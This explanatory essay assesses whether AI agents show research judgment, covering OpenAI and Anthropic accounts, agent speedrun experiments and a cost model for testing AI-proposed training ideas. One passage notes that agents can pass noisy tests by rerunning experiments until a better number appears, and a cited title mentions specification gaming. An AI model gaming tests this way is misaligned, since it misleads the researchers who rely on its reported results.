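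A proposal can sound original and still fail for a reason that becomes obvious in the first week of work, and foreseeing such failures is a large part of research judgment. The first study alone would have given the misleading impression that AI already had better ideas than experts. The model that generated the AI ideas is more than two years old, so the results are more useful for learning how to test AI's judgment than for estimating how good it is now.

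### What happens inside the companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reports that the research staff used 3.1 hours of work by agents for every hour of human labour. OpenAI sorted this work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results. Agents did more in every phase than in January, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

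This measures what people delegate, which can differ from what agents can do. Researchers might keep the planning because they enjoy it, or because a bad plan wastes more than a bad line of code. But other evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents also lack the ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

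OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update. Pretraining researchers said they had worked out some decisions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another was sure that he or she still had a better sense of which ideas deserve attention, but not at all sure that this would last. The researchers were judging their own importance, so their answers may flatter them. Still, even a few useful suggestions in pretraining are worth noting, because that is where OpenAI's progress sped up most in 2026.

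Anthropic's account sounds very different but may describe much the same situation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. If a project involves a thousand choices about what to try next and people make only 50 of them, their share is 5%, but those 50 may include which question to study and when to give up. Anthropic limits its claim to incremental work between major changes of approach.

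Agents show better judgment when experiments take little time and computing power. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models, had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to train a network to recognise small pictures as fast as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the existing record and introduced new ideas, whereas earlier models had made only shallow changes. Judgment therefore seems to be improving from one model to the next, at least where an agent can find out within minutes whether it was right.

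### An avalanche of simple ideas?

Pachocki expects much more. In March 2026 he said he would let AI run experiments but not "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. By November he was writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He gave 2027 as an early date, not the most likely one, and OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

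He starts by observing that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If many remain undiscovered, a system that could search tirelessly might find many of them quickly. He offers mathematics as a preview. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single thread of its internal chat.

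The analogy between mathematics and deep learning holds in several respects. Both fields have a literature too large for anyone to read in full, and both reward people who combine known ideas in a new way. The 32-bit correction to reinforcement learning and the use of stronger weight decay show that simple improvements that require few resources can go unused in deep learning for years. Mathematics also shows that models can gain an ability abruptly. OpenAI's earlier models worked on the same kinds of problems without comparable results, so the weak performance of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's test is poor evidence about what a model will do a year later.

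The comparison with mathematics fails because training ideas are harder to check than proofs. A program such as Lean can check a finished proof with little computation, and a proof that passes remains correct in every setting. No similar check exists for a training idea, which may help a small model but harm a large one, work only with certain settings, or seem to work because of luck. Agents can also pass a noisy test without a real improvement by rerunning an experiment until they get a better number, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however many times they submit it.

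Reinforcement learning can reward a model for every valid proof, but to reward good research judgment the same way, a developer would have to run an experiment for each attempt. An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would make many of these experiments unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues used AI reviewers that rejected two bad papers, but gave them no good ones, so the reviewers might reject everything.

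The computing power needed for testing does not necessarily rule out an avalanche, however. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 changes to pretraining, of which 10 are good. A company tests all of them in small models, the ones that pass in larger models, and the ones that pass again in still larger models. In each round, 90% of the good ideas pass, and 5% of the bad ones pass by chance.

| Operations per test | Cost of one test | Ideas tested | Total cost | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass |
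|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $250 | 10,000 | $2.5 million | 9 | 500 |
| 10^22 | $25,000 | 509 | $13 million | 8 | 25 |
| 10^24 | $2.5 million | 33 | $83 million | 7 | 1 |

After the first round, fewer than 2% of the surviving ideas are good, so a company that trusted small experiments alone would mostly adopt useless changes. But the full search costs less than $100 million, compared with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. If the AI had good enough judgment to discard nine tenths of the bad ideas before anybody tested them, the cost would fall to around $30 million.

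This result depends on the assumption that small tests pass 90% of the good ideas. For changes that help only large models, the figure might be 10%, and the first round would then eliminate nine of the ten good ideas. Testing all 10,000 ideas at 10^24 operations each would avoid this but cost $25 billion. The real costs could also be higher, because many changes need careful tuning before they improve a model and good ideas often interfere with one another when a developer combines them.

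If an avalanche comes in 2027, it will therefore probably begin with ideas that help even small models, such as better ways of choosing training text or preventing overfitting. Companies would still need large experiments to find ideas that help only at full scale, and AI would be less useful for this unless it learned to predict the results before anyone ran the experiments.
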